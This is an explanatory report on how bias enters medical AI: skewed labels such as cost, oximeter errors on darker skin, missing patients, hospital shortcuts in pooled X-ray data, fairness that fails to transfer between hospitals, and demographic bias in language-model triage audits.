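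The first row shows that a hospital may not fix an imported model by retraining it on local patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those marked for enrolment by the original algorithm, which was trained on national data, and 14.1% of those marked by the new cost model, which was trained on the hospital's own patients. The samples differ slightly, so the drop may not be real, but training on local data with the same label did not raise the share of Black patients.

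Obermeyer and colleagues also estimated that Black patients would make up 46.5% of those marked for enrolment if the algorithm had no racial gap in health at a given score. They simulated this by repeatedly swapping a healthier white patient just above the cutoff for a sicker Black patient just below it. The simulation used patients' actual health during the year, which is not available to a model in advance, so the estimate is not a forecast of what a new label would achieve.

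After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country, about 75 times as many as in the hospital's dataset. The bias remained. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same patients, inputs and training process but changed the prediction target from future cost to an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

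This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias. The 84% refers to predictions in a dataset, so it does not show that patients became healthier. The new label may also understate need, because a condition gets into the record only if a clinician diagnoses it, and the Black patients at the hospital had fewer outpatient visits than the white patients despite being sicker.

Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from each score band, at the same rates, the figure would have been 18.3%. Picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have made it 26.9%.

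### Oximeters that overestimate oxygen

In the cost example, the records were accurate, but the developers chose the wrong one to predict. In other cases, the record itself is wrong. A pulse oximeter, usually clipped to a finger, estimates the oxygen in the blood from how much of its light passes through the body. Melanin, the pigment in darker skin, absorbs some of that light, which can make the estimate wrong. Barbosa da Silva, Birminghamm and colleagues (2026), in *Bias-Mitigated AI as a Foundation for Resilient and Effective Health Systems*, trace this error to manufacturers initially calibrating the device on groups of people who were not diverse enough.

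Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared US hospital patients' oximeter readings with blood tests taken within ten minutes of the readings. They looked at readings of 92% to 96%, which seem safe, and counted how often the blood test showed less than 88%, which is dangerously low. At the University of Michigan's hospital, this happened in 11.7% of Black patients' measurements and 3.6% of white patients'. In intensive care units at 178 other hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

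*Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one manufacturer's sensors, objects that Sjoding and colleagues and most later researchers pooled readings from many companies' devices. If some devices are accurate and others are not, pooling makes the accurate ones look worse than they are. AI developers still face a problem because hospital datasets also pool devices, and a developer who does not know which device took each reading cannot discard readings from the inaccurate devices.

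Two other studies support the basic finding. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found more undetected low oxygen among Black patients in general wards of US veterans' hospitals, so the gap also exists outside intensive care. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concluded that Black patients probably have undetected low oxygen more often than white patients, with Asian, Latinx and Indigenous patients in between. The review found too little evidence to conclude firmly how much the difference harms patients.

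#### Faulty inputs and faulty labels

A simple way to describe the error is

reading = true oxygen + group offset + random error

Suppose readings in one group are 3 percentage points too high on average, with a typical random error of 2 points. Averaging 100 readings reduces the random error to about 0.2 points, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to about 0.02, but both averages are still about 3 points too high.

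More data can help if the oximeter reading is an input to the model and the label is something recorded correctly, such as death. With enough patients from the affected group, and some way to tell the groups apart, the model could learn that a reading of 94% means more danger in that group. If the label itself comes from the oximeter, such as "low oxygen", the model has no correct answer from which to learn the difference.

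Even in the first case, a model could probably recover only part of what the oximeter missed, because no later adjustment can restore information that the device failed to capture. In the Michigan data, the oximeter's AUC for detecting low oxygen was 0.84 in Black patients and 0.89 in white patients. A constant offset within a group would not change how the readings rank its members, so the lower AUC suggests that readings for Black patients are also less informative. The veterans' study likewise found both a larger offset and worse precision.

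A faulty reading can become a label in the diagnosis of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly weakens or stops during sleep. Doctors often count a breathing disturbance only if the oximeter shows a large enough fall in oxygen. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study by Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group. They identified disturbances from airflow and measured the proportion that also met a standard criterion of a 4% fall in oxygen. It was 21% lower for Black than for white participants in one large research cohort and 20% lower in another.

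Suppose a white patient has 18 counted events an hour, which is moderate apnoea under the usual cutoff of 15. A Black patient with the same breathing might have about 14 counted events and be diagnosed with mild apnoea. A model trained on these diagnoses would learn to make the same distinction.

Azarbarzin and colleagues did not test an AI system, and they say only that the oxygen-based scoring may explain the difference. But a severity score based on heart rate showed no comparable racial gap. It was also associated with later heart disease or death among Black participants in both cohorts, whereas the oxygen-based scores were not significantly associated with either. One cohort was the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis, so recruiting a diverse group did not correct the measurement.

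The reference value can be wrong even if the device measures accurately. Barbosa da Silva and colleagues give the example of lung function tests that apply a "correction" for race. Suppose a patient breathes out 3.0 litres and the expected value is 4.0 litres, so the result is 75% of normal, below a cutoff of 80%. If a correction lowers the expected value by a tenth, to 3.6 litres, the same breath is 83% of normal and the patient is recorded as healthy.

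#### What the FDA has done

Regulators have long known about the oximeter problem. Michael Lipnick and colleagues say in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* that the first reports of poor performance on darker skin are nearly 40 years old. The FDA updated its guidance in 2013 and, according to MedTech Dive, first warned about accuracy in 2021.

The FDA then published new draft guidance in January 2025, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), which recommends how manufacturers should test and label the devices, partly because of concerns about skin pigment. Under the draft, if a device performs comparably across skin tones, its label should state this prominently. The agency also asks makers of existing oximeters to evaluate them, and generally intends to review a labelling change within 30 days if new clinical data support it and the device is unchanged.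 Lipnick and colleagues call the draft a great step forward but warn that it could have unintended negative consequences without refinement.

The FDA's draft guidance on oximeters is not binding and is marked "not for implementation". In the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the guidance appears only on a list of documents under construction, below both priority lists. It moved up in the plan for fiscal 2027, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is still a second-tier priority.

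Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports a typical error of 1.6% across diverse skin tones for Philips's new sensor, and Medtronic says it designed its new processor to give more consistent readings across skin tones. Both claims come from the manufacturers, and a single error figure for everyone could hide a larger error in one group.

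Better oximeters would improve future records, but they would not correct the readings already in hospital archives, which developers will keep using for years. The better oximeters may also take longer to reach some countries. Barbosa da Silva and colleagues point out that Latin America and the Caribbean import most of their medical devices and do not calibrate them locally, which could make the error worse there.

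### Patients who never reach a clinic

Health records can also mislead because information is missing from them. In Wits University's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?* (2026), Rennie Naidoo argues that an apparently objective assessment of need in southern Africa may instead reflect who can get to a clinic and which clinics have digital systems. Patients who move between provinces can leave part of their medical history behind. Laboratories that sequence viruses are concentrated in major centres, so samples from an outbreak elsewhere may wait a long time for analysis or never get it.

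A dataset can include everyone in a group and still record their health wrongly. Suppose a town and a village each have 1,000 people, all on the health register, and 100 people in each have the same disease. Doctors diagnose 80 of the sick people in the town but only 20 in the village, because the village is far from the clinic. The register shows a disease rate of 8% in the town and 2% in the village. If a model treats a missing diagnosis as good health, it will underestimate the villagers' risk, and a health ministry that relied on it would send its next clinic to the town.

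Adding records from nine more villages with the same access to care would give 10,000 villagers and 200 diagnoses, which is still a rate of 2%. Testing 500 randomly chosen villagers would find about 50 cases, or 10%. A small survey that tests people where they live can therefore correct an error that would remain in a much larger set of routine records.

The 20 villagers with a diagnosis are probably not typical either. People who travel a long way to a clinic tend to be sicker when they arrive, so a model may learn to recognise only advanced disease. Alderman and colleagues note that records from underserved groups are also more likely to be incomplete or inaccurate. Analysts sometimes remove people who do not fit a dataset's categories or combine small groups under "other".

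Naidoo's article uses a conceptual framework and does not measure the size of these effects. It describes a South African programme that had used 33 mobile clinics with AI-assisted chest X-rays to screen more than 450,000 people for tuberculosis by December 2024. Such screening can find patients whom clinic records miss, but its data still depend on where the mobile clinics go and who agrees to a scan.

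### Knee pain: a better label and more diverse patients

Better labels and better representation can work together. Doctors usually grade knee arthritis from an X-ray, and Black patients report more pain than white patients whose knees have the same grade. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress. Or the grades might miss some of the damage, in which case a model trained to copy them would miss it too.

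In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from their knee X-rays. Comparing patients with the same doctor's grade reduced the difference in pain between Black and white patients by only 9%, while comparing patients with the same network score reduced it by 43%.

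Much of the unexplained pain therefore seems to come from something visible in the knee that the usual grades leave out. More X-rays with the old label would only have trained the network to reproduce those grades more accurately. The improvement depended on both the new label and the racial and socioeconomic diversity of the training set, because the network had to be trained on X-rays from the patients whose pain the grades failed to explain.

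The study did not test whether the new scores lead to better treatment. They could affect decisions about knee replacement, because doctors consider how severe the arthritis is.

### Ferryman's argument about representative data

The anthropologist Kadija Ferryman thinks discussions of biased datasets usually miss the larger problem. In an essay for the University of Oslo, Ferryman recalls asking the developers of a prostate cancer tool how they had dealt with racial disparities in the disease. They replied that their dataset was representative.

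For Ferryman, representative data is only a starting point. Black men in the US are more likely to get prostate cancer and to die of it. They are also less likely to get a diagnostic MRI scan or the treatment that guidelines recommend, and they wait longer for treatment. Some evidence suggests that Black and white men who receive similar care have similar outcomes. A representative dataset would record the results of that worse care, and a model trained on it could treat them as a feature of the disease in Black men.

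Ferryman calls health data "political artifacts", meaning that they reflect how a society distributes power, and wants historians, sociologists and anthropologists on the teams that build medical AI. Removing race from the inputs would not be enough to prevent bias. The cost algorithm supports this, since it was biased even though it never used race.

The same case is also the best evidence that data shaped by past inequality can still be used. The records still contained the unequal spending, but a different label removed most of its effect on the scores. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label biases "are fixable" without new statistical techniques. Their solution did require the kind of knowledge Ferryman asks for, because someone had to understand why equally sick patients had different bills.

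Relabelling also requires that a better measure exists. The hospital's records contained diagnoses and blood tests that showed how ill its patients were. But if a man with prostate cancer never had an MRI scan, relabelling cannot recover what it would have shown. Developers would then need new measurements, and the health system would need to provide the missing care.

Finding the fault in the cost algorithm also required access that outsiders rarely have. An industry comparison of the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, had measured how well they predicted cost, so it could not reveal the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a hospital, independently of the manufacturer, and could link each score to the patient's later health. Privacy rules kept them from publishing those records, so they released their code with a synthetic dataset. Other researchers can follow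 the method, but they need a hospital's cooperation to apply it to real patient data.

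## Why pooled and very large datasets can leave gaps between groups

A single hospital rarely has enough patients from every group, so developers often pool images or records from several hospitals. Pooling gives a model more patients to learn from, and usually more varied ones. But hospitals differ in their equipment and in the share of their patients who have a given disease, and a model can learn those differences along with the signs of the disease, even if every label is correct.

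### How a model learns to recognise the hospital

Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. The hospital an X-ray came from can be a shortcut.

In an invented example, hospital A specialises in lung disease and hospital B is a general hospital. Pneumonia shows on 4,000 of 10,000 X-rays at hospital A and 500 of 10,000 at hospital B. At both hospitals, a faint shadow appears on 80% of the X-rays with pneumonia and 20% of those without it.

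1. A developer trains a model on hospital A's images. Of the patients with a shadow, 3,200 have pneumonia and 1,200 do not, so the model learns to flag every shadow.
2. The developer adds hospital B's images. Of B's patients with a shadow, 400 have pneumonia and 1,900 do not, so flagging them is usually wrong.
3. The two hospitals' scanners leave slightly different traces in the images, for instance in the contrast. Training favours anything that lowers the total error, and these traces help to lower it. The model learns to flag shadows on A's images and clear them on B's.

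| Patients | Accuracy when trained on A | Accuracy when trained on A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, pneumonia | 80% | 80% |
| Hospital A, no pneumonia | 80% | 80% |
| Hospital B, pneumonia | 80% | 0% |
| Hospital B, no pneumonia | 80% | 100% |
| Everyone | 80% | 87.5% |

Adding hospital B's patients raised the model's average accuracy, but the model now misses every case of pneumonia at hospital B. If the scanners had left no traces in the images, the model would have kept flagging every shadow, because 3,600 of the 6,700 patients with a shadow have pneumonia.

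A lower threshold for hospital B would fix this example, since B's patients with a shadow still get higher scores than those without. Real cases can be harder to fix. A model that gets much of its accuracy by recognizing the scanner may learn less about the disease, and its errors may change when a hospital replaces its equipment.

### What happened when researchers added a second hospital

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how often pooling does this kind of damage in *When More is Less*. They used four public collections of chest X-rays, three from the US and one from Spain, and nine labels such as pneumonia and enlarged heart. For each pair of hospitals, they trained one model on the first hospital's images and another on images from both, then tested the two models on new images from both hospitals.

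This gave 108 comparisons. In each one, they measured accuracy separately for sick and healthy patients at each hospital and took the lowest of the four figures, called the worst-group accuracy. Adding the second hospital's data lowered this figure in 47 comparisons (43%) and raised it in 61.

The results suggest that shortcuts caused most of the falls. In 37 of the 47 cases, the pooled model became more accurate for patients whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from their hospital alone (sick patients at the hospital with more disease and healthy patients at the other) and less accurate for everyone else. Learning more about the disease should not make the model less accurate for any group.

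Neural networks can also easily identify which hospital an X-ray came from. Using only an 8 by 8 pixel patch from the centre of the image, a network picked the correct one of the four hospitals 73% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Models trained only to detect disease also contained enough information to tell hospitals apart almost perfectly, including hospitals whose images were not in their training data.

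Adding data from a second hospital nearly always improved results for enlarged hearts but often worsened them for pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so a model relies less on which hospital the image came from. For most diseases, results were worse when the added hospital had a lower rate of the disease than the first.

One remedy is to balance the data by discarding healthy patients' images from the hospital with less disease until the two hospitals' disease rates match. Balancing improved the pooled model in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had done harm, and in 33 of those the pooled model then beat the model trained on one hospital. But balancing made the pooled model worse in 26 of the 61 cases where pooling had helped, probably because it discarded useful images. Overall, adding a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 27% of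 comparisons when the data were balanced and 43% when they were not.

The groups in this experiment were the sick and healthy patients at each hospital, so it did not measure gaps by race or sex, though such gaps could follow if the hospitals serve different populations. Worst-group accuracy was low throughout, with a median of 36% for enlarged heart and 16% for pneumonia. It also depends on the threshold for classifying a patient as sick, so some of the drops in accuracy might disappear if each hospital chose its own threshold.

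### Race in X-rays, and corrections that failed elsewhere

A model can also detect patient characteristics that a doctor cannot see in the image. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) showed that AI can recognise a patient's recorded race from medical images. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three experienced radiologists tried to do the same with 480 chest X-rays and did barely better than chance. A simple classifier that used an AI model's internal features identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78.

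A model that can detect a patient's race may not use it to predict disease. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for signs that models do. Their preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), describes 3,456 models trained on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. Models whose internal features contained more information about patients' age, race or sex tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease. For age and the label "no finding", the correlation was 0.82. This fits the idea that models use these traits as shortcuts but does not prove it, because age and disease can both change how a chest looks.

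They then tried several correction methods. One gave extra weight to whichever group had the highest error. Another used a second network to predict each patient's group from the model's internal features, and adjusted the model until those predictions failed.

The corrections worked on new images from the Boston hospital. Ordinary models missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some corrected models closed this gap while keeping a similar AUC. For the "no finding" label, however, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration.

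Yang, Zhang and colleagues next tested the models on five other collections, from the US, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a high AUC in Boston usually had a high AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. They examined 16 combinations of a disease and a patient characteristic. In five of them, the models with the smallest gaps in Boston tended to have the largest gaps elsewhere. In three more, the gap in Boston only weakly predicted the gap elsewhere. In the other eight it predicted the gap reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.98 for fluid around the lungs in different age groups.

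Newer results also show that gaps vary between hospitals. In Lotfinia and colleagues' 2026 study, for example, the racial gap in false alarms was significant for about twice as many models at one hospital as at the other. Yang, Liu and colleagues compared a model trained on labels with one trained on radiologists' written reports. The report-trained model had smaller gaps on images from the Boston hospital that supplied its training data, but generally larger gaps on images from other hospitals.

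### Why equal error rates do not carry over

Distribution shift is a difference between the patients or conditions in a model's training data and those where the model is used. It often makes a model perform worse for everyone. In *Deep learning for tubes and lines detection in critical illness*, Wongveerasin, Tongdee and Saiviroonporn (2024) tested a model that checks whether breathing tubes, feeding tubes and catheters are placed correctly. Its AUC was 0.967 on images from the public collection used to train it, but 0.70 on X-rays from 303 intensive care patients in Bangkok.

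Part of that drop may have come from harder images. Two trainee radiologists scored about 0.60 on the feeding tubes, not much better than the model's 0.54, though only 39 patients had a feeding tube. For breathing tubes, a fixed rule based on the distance between the tube's tip and the point where the windpipe divides raised a modified model's AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 without additional training patients from Bangkok.

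Such losses are common. A review cited by Wongveerasin and colleagues found that 70 of 86 algorithms performed at least somewhat worse on outside data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, reports that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients a model correctly identifies as healthy) at other sites.

Some claims about particular populations have weaker support. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* (2026) reports that chest X-ray models perform much worse in African populations, but the study it cites used blood tests and vital signs from patients in the UK and Vietnam (Yang, Clifton and colleagues, *Mitigating machine learning bias between high income and low–middle income countries*, 2024).

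Distribution shift creates a gap between groups when it affects one group more than another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues express this as a sum:

gap in the new hospital = gap in the old hospital + change in group 1's error − change in group 2's error

One model was trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays with no sign of disease. There, it wrongly cleared sick women and sick men at rates only 0.1 percentage points apart. On images from Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, so the gap grew to 3.2 points.

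A different mix of mild and severe disease could cause such a change. Suppose a model finds 95% of severe cases and 55% of mild ones in every group. At the first hospital, 70% of the sick patients in group A have severe disease, compared with 30% in group B. The model therefore finds 83% of the cases in group A and 67% in group B.

The developer closes the gap by lowering the threshold for group B. The model now finds 97% of B's severe cases and 77% of its mild ones, but also gives more false alarms. At a second hospital, half of the sick patients in each group have severe disease.

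| Hospital and threshold | Cases found in A | Cases found in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital, same threshold | 83% | 67% | 16 points, against B |
| First hospital, lower threshold for B | 83% | 83% | None |
| Second hospital, same threshold | 75% | 75% | None |
| Second hospital, lower threshold for B | 75% | 87% | 12 points, against A |

The correction that made the model fair at the first hospital makes it unfair at the second, where it needed no correction. With more data from the first hospital, the developer could estimate that hospital's threshold more precisely, but it would still be the wrong threshold for the second.

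A developer who has no data from the new hospital can still improve the chance that a model will have small gaps between groups there. In 42 tests on outside data, Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that choosing the model with the least demographic information in its internal features led to smaller gaps, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap in the original data. But removing that information is not always sensible, because some of it is medically relevant, as sex is to breast cancer risk.

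In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) argue that the right remedy depends on what has changed between the two places, and they propose statistical tests to identify it. In the two medical applications they studied, the changes were more complex than researchers often assume, so a correction designed for a single kind of change may not be enough.

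### Image-and-text models for radiology

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. This broader training might reduce gaps between groups.

Yang, Liu and colleagues mainly tested CheXzero, a model trained on chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. A user gives the model two sentences, one saying that the patient has a disease and one saying that the patient does not, and it scores how well each fits the image. The researchers found a similar pattern in KAD, a second model of this type.

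On 666 X-rays from Stanford, the model CheXzero matched or beat three radiologists at detecting several findings, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94. But its rates of missed disease differed more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' rates did on the same images. Among 48 findings that the model detected reasonably well in a Spanish collection, the gap between women and men exceeded 5 percentage points for 31, and the gap between the youngest and oldest adults exceeded 20 points for 45.

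The evidence is weaker for some groups than for others. If the 666 images had the same racial mix as the full Stanford collection, only about 36 showed Black patients. Some findings in the Spanish collection appeared in little more than 100 images, which makes the most extreme gaps unreliable.

The threshold may also explain part of the result. In the Boston data, groups whose disease the model missed more often also tended to get fewer false alarms. A single threshold can produce this pattern when disease rates differ between groups. The threshold is unlikely to explain the whole result, though, because the radiologists' readings of the same patients showed smaller gaps between groups.

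CheXzero is a poor test of very large medical datasets because all its chest X-rays came from one Boston hospital. It started from CLIP, OpenAI's general model of images and text, and the audit shows that this broad training followed by medical training at one site did not remove the gaps. The audit did not test the effect of training on millions of X-rays from many countries.

### Language models given identical cases

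Large language models are trained on far more text than any hospital could supply. Researchers test them for bias by writing a medical case, changing only the patient's identity and checking whether the answer changes. Since the medical facts stay the same, any consistent difference in the answers comes from the change in identity.

A language model may also give different answers to the same question by chance. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes one way to avoid this. The researchers set each model to always choose its most likely next word, then compared its answers to the same case with and without the added detail. They also instructed the models to consider only clinical severity.

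Mahmud Omar and colleagues published the best-known audit of this type in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other groups. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

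Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o and eight open models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi, in a smaller, earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*. GPT-4o recommended a mental health assessment 73% more often for homeless patients than for patients with no stated background. The effects on urgency were much smaller. Across all the models, describing a patient as Black, homeless, Native American or transgender raised the urgency score by 0.015 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1.

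Larger models were not fairer in that study. Qwen 2 came in versions with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Compared with patients with no stated background, high-income patients had a score for further testing that was 3.5% higher in the smaller version and 7.4% higher in the larger one.

UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary of the published audit, says the differences in how AI tools treated patients did not match what real doctors would recommend. Doctors might have good reasons to treat some patients differently, for example if homeless patients are more likely to have an untreated mental illness. The summary also reports that changing the instructions reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases, so this helped but did not fully solve the problem.

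#### Results for newer models

Audits of newer models disagree. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 emergency cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5 seemed worse on several measures. But it was the least biased model in *FairMedQA* (2025), a test based on medical questions. Its accuracy differed by 3 percentage points between groups, compared with more than 19 for the worst model. GPT-5-Mini was also 13 points more accurate than GPT-4.1-Mini, and its gap between groups was 8 points smaller.

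The two tests measure different things. A medical question has a correct answer, and a better model is more likely to give it whoever the patient is. Whether to order another scan is often a matter of judgement, so a patient's income or housing can more easily affect the recommendation. Greater medical knowledge might therefore reduce gaps in accuracy between groups without much reducing gaps in the care recommended.

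*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published radiology cases. The study varied the patient's stated race and sex, and tested each model with images and with written descriptions of the images.

They concluded that the models were biased after finding statistically significant differences in 10 of 216 comparisons by race and in four comparisons by sex. But they used a 5% significance level without correcting for the number of tests. Even if the models were unbiased, about 11 of the 216 comparisons by race would be significant by chance, as would about four of the 72 comparisons by sex that the design implies.

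The study therefore provides little evidence of racial or sex bias in diagnosis. With written descriptions, GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 80.5% and 82.3% for every combination of race, sex and type of instruction. *Trustworthiness of LLMs in Grading and Demographic Fairness in Medical RAG* likewise found no significant change in accuracy when researchers changed the patient's stated gender or ethnicity. However, changing a word in the case description does not change the X-ray, so Horiuchi and colleagues' test could not show whether a model reads images of Black and white patients equally well.

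Results for other decisions are less reassuring. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an audit in which changing a patient's gender altered 9.9% to 43.8% of emergency triage decisions, depending on which of five commercial models made them. It also describes an audit that compared models' decisions with patients' later outcomes and found harmful changes in priority linked to psychiatric history, homelessness, age and substance use, but none linked to race, language or insurance.

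Bias also varies with the task and the model. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an audit of three Chinese models, found that Baichuan was more likely than Qwen or Ernie to leave ethnic minorities out of teaching cases, while Qwen recommended less pain medication for women.

In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, researchers asked models to invent patients with 15 conditions. GPT-4 produced too many men for 14 of the conditions, by an average of 30%. GPT-4o did so for 11, by an average of 19%, and produced too many women for the other four.

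None of these comparisons between versions isolates the effect of more training data, because developers change their training methods at the same time. They show that a newer model can improve on one measure but not on another. Most audits also test commercial models through online services that do not fix the model version, so their results may not apply to the model a hospital uses a year later.

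### When larger and more varied datasets help every group

Good evidence also supports pooling. Compton and colleagues found that it raised worst-group accuracy in 61 of 108 comparisons, even without steps to prevent shortcuts. When they balanced disease rates and kept the amount of training data constant, pooling lowered worst-group accuracy in only 16% of comparisons. More varied data therefore helped in most cases once the hospital was a weaker predictor of disease.

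The number of images also mattered. Pooling without balancing did harm in 51% of comparisons when the total number of images stayed the same, but in 43% when the second hospital's images were added to the first's. Extra images are especially useful if the first hospital's data include very few sick patients and the second's include many.

Compton and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment by Zech and colleagues in which training on two sources gave better average accuracy and AUC than training on either alone. The two findings are compatible. In the pneumonia example, pooling raised average accuracy by 7.5 points even though the model stopped detecting the disease at hospital B.

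Adding more data from the same hospital avoids the shortcut that a new hospital can introduce, which may partly explain why extra records reduced the error for every ethnic group in the intensive care study by Chen and colleagues. Training across several centres is more useful when the model will be used in many places. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* lists it among the methods that improved results at outside sites.

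Before pooling, developers can compare disease rates between the hospitals and check whether a simple model can identify which hospital an image came from. They can then measure the pooled model's accuracy separately for sick and healthy patients at each hospital, and compare it with a model trained on one hospital's data. These checks require a dataset that records the hospital, and preferably the department and scanner, for every image.

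Even a carefully pooled dataset cannot include every place where people will use a model trained on it. Mitchell, Dee and Celi (2021), in *Generalisability through local validation*, support collecting more diverse data but note that this will take time. In the meantime, they argue, hospitals can use models built on existing datasets if someone first tests and recalibrates the results for the different patient groups there.

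## How choices in design, testing and use produce bias

Testing an imported model on local patients, as Mitchell, Dee and Celi recommend, helps only if someone picks the right groups to compare and acts on the result. People make choices like these throughout a product's life. In *Bias by Design?*, Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés (2025) compared nine published schemes for classifying bias in AI. All nine cover data, model building and use in practice. Five also cover the choice of problem, and two of the nine cover monitoring after release.

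### Choosing the problem and the goal

Before anyone collects data, someone decides which problem to solve. Barbosa da Silva and colleagues warn that tools for hospitals and specialists can overshadow the needs of primary care, where data and research are scarcer. A patient who sees only a village nurse gains nothing from an excellent model for reading MRI scans. Testing that model on subgroups would not reveal the problem, because people who never get a scan are not in any of the subgroups.

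A model's intended use also matters. *In medicine, how do we machine learn anything real?* (Ghassemi and Nsoesie, 2022) describes a model that predicted which patients would miss hospital appointments. The model was still biased after personal details were removed because it used patients' past missed appointments. Some patients had probably missed those because they could not afford transport or childcare.

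The same model, with the same accuracy, can penalise or help poorer patients depending on how a clinic uses it. Suppose a model correctly predicts that patients without a car will miss 40% of their appointments. If the clinic books two of them into each slot to avoid wasting time, both will turn up 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and one will have to wait. The clinic could instead use the prediction to offer those patients a lift. Ghassemi and Nsoesie report that targeted help, such as with transport or childcare, cut missed appointments by an average of 9% across 12 clinics.

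Developers also decide what counts as success. The algorithm that predicted the cost of care succeeded by its developers' measure because it predicted spending well.

### Categories, comparison groups and built-in rules

Arias-Duart and colleagues looked for bias in a Spanish national project on AI for diseases of old age, mainly by interviewing the people involved. In a study of hearing loss, the researchers had recorded participants' jobs using standard categories that did not include homemakers. When they added that category, it applied to 35% of the women and none of the men. A model that used people's jobs to estimate their exposure to noise would have had poor data on those women.

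The project's researchers also had trouble finding older people without the diseases they were studying, so the healthy comparison groups tended to be younger than the patients. A model trained on such data can score well by recognising signs of age rather than disease. Recruiting more volunteers in the same way would only strengthen this shortcut. The researchers would need to find healthy people of the right age, which takes more time and money.

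Other choices narrowed the range of patients. Most participants lived in cities because the hospitals were there, and one study used a private hospital, whose patients tend to be wealthier. Better data could fix these faults, but only if someone notices them.

Some faults may not come from a dataset. Ghassemi and Nsoesie describe what happened to the legal scholar Patricia Williams, whose hospital had recorded her as Black. An algorithm for osteoporosis care could not produce a recommendation for her. When she changed the entry to white, it moved on to questions about her family history and past fractures. If a programmer wrote that behaviour in as a rule, adding more patient data would not remove it.

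### Who builds medical AI

Barbosa da Silva and colleagues argue that teams of similar people miss problems like these, and that developers should work with clinicians, ethicists and representatives of the affected communities. Celi, Cellini and colleagues (2022), in *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities*, studied who does the research. They searched PubMed, a large index of medical literature, for 2019 papers on AI and found 30,576. Reviewers screened 2,000 by hand, and a language model trained on their decisions sorted the rest. This left 7,314 original studies that applied AI to human medicine.

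Reviewers read two random samples of 300 papers each to find out where the data came from, and 505 of those papers named a country. Celi and colleagues identified authors' countries from the institutions listed on all 7,314 papers.

| Country | Share of datasets | Share of authors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 40.8% | 18.4% |
| China | 13.7% | 24.0% |
| United Kingdom | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| Germany | 5.7% | 6.5% |

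Only two of the 505 datasets came from Africa, one from Zambia and one from South Africa. Radiology accounted for 40.4% of the papers, compared with 9.1% for pathology, probably because hospitals already store many digital images. This fits the concern that developers choose problems for which data are easy to get.

In a medical paper, the first author is usually the person who did most of the work, and the last author is usually the head of the team. Data experts such as statisticians made up 59.6% of first authors and 53.9% of last authors, while clinicians made up 36.5% and 41.4%. Men made up 73.6% of first authors and 79.5% of last authors. The paper gives a combined figure for men of 74.1%, though the simple average of the two percentages is 76.6%.

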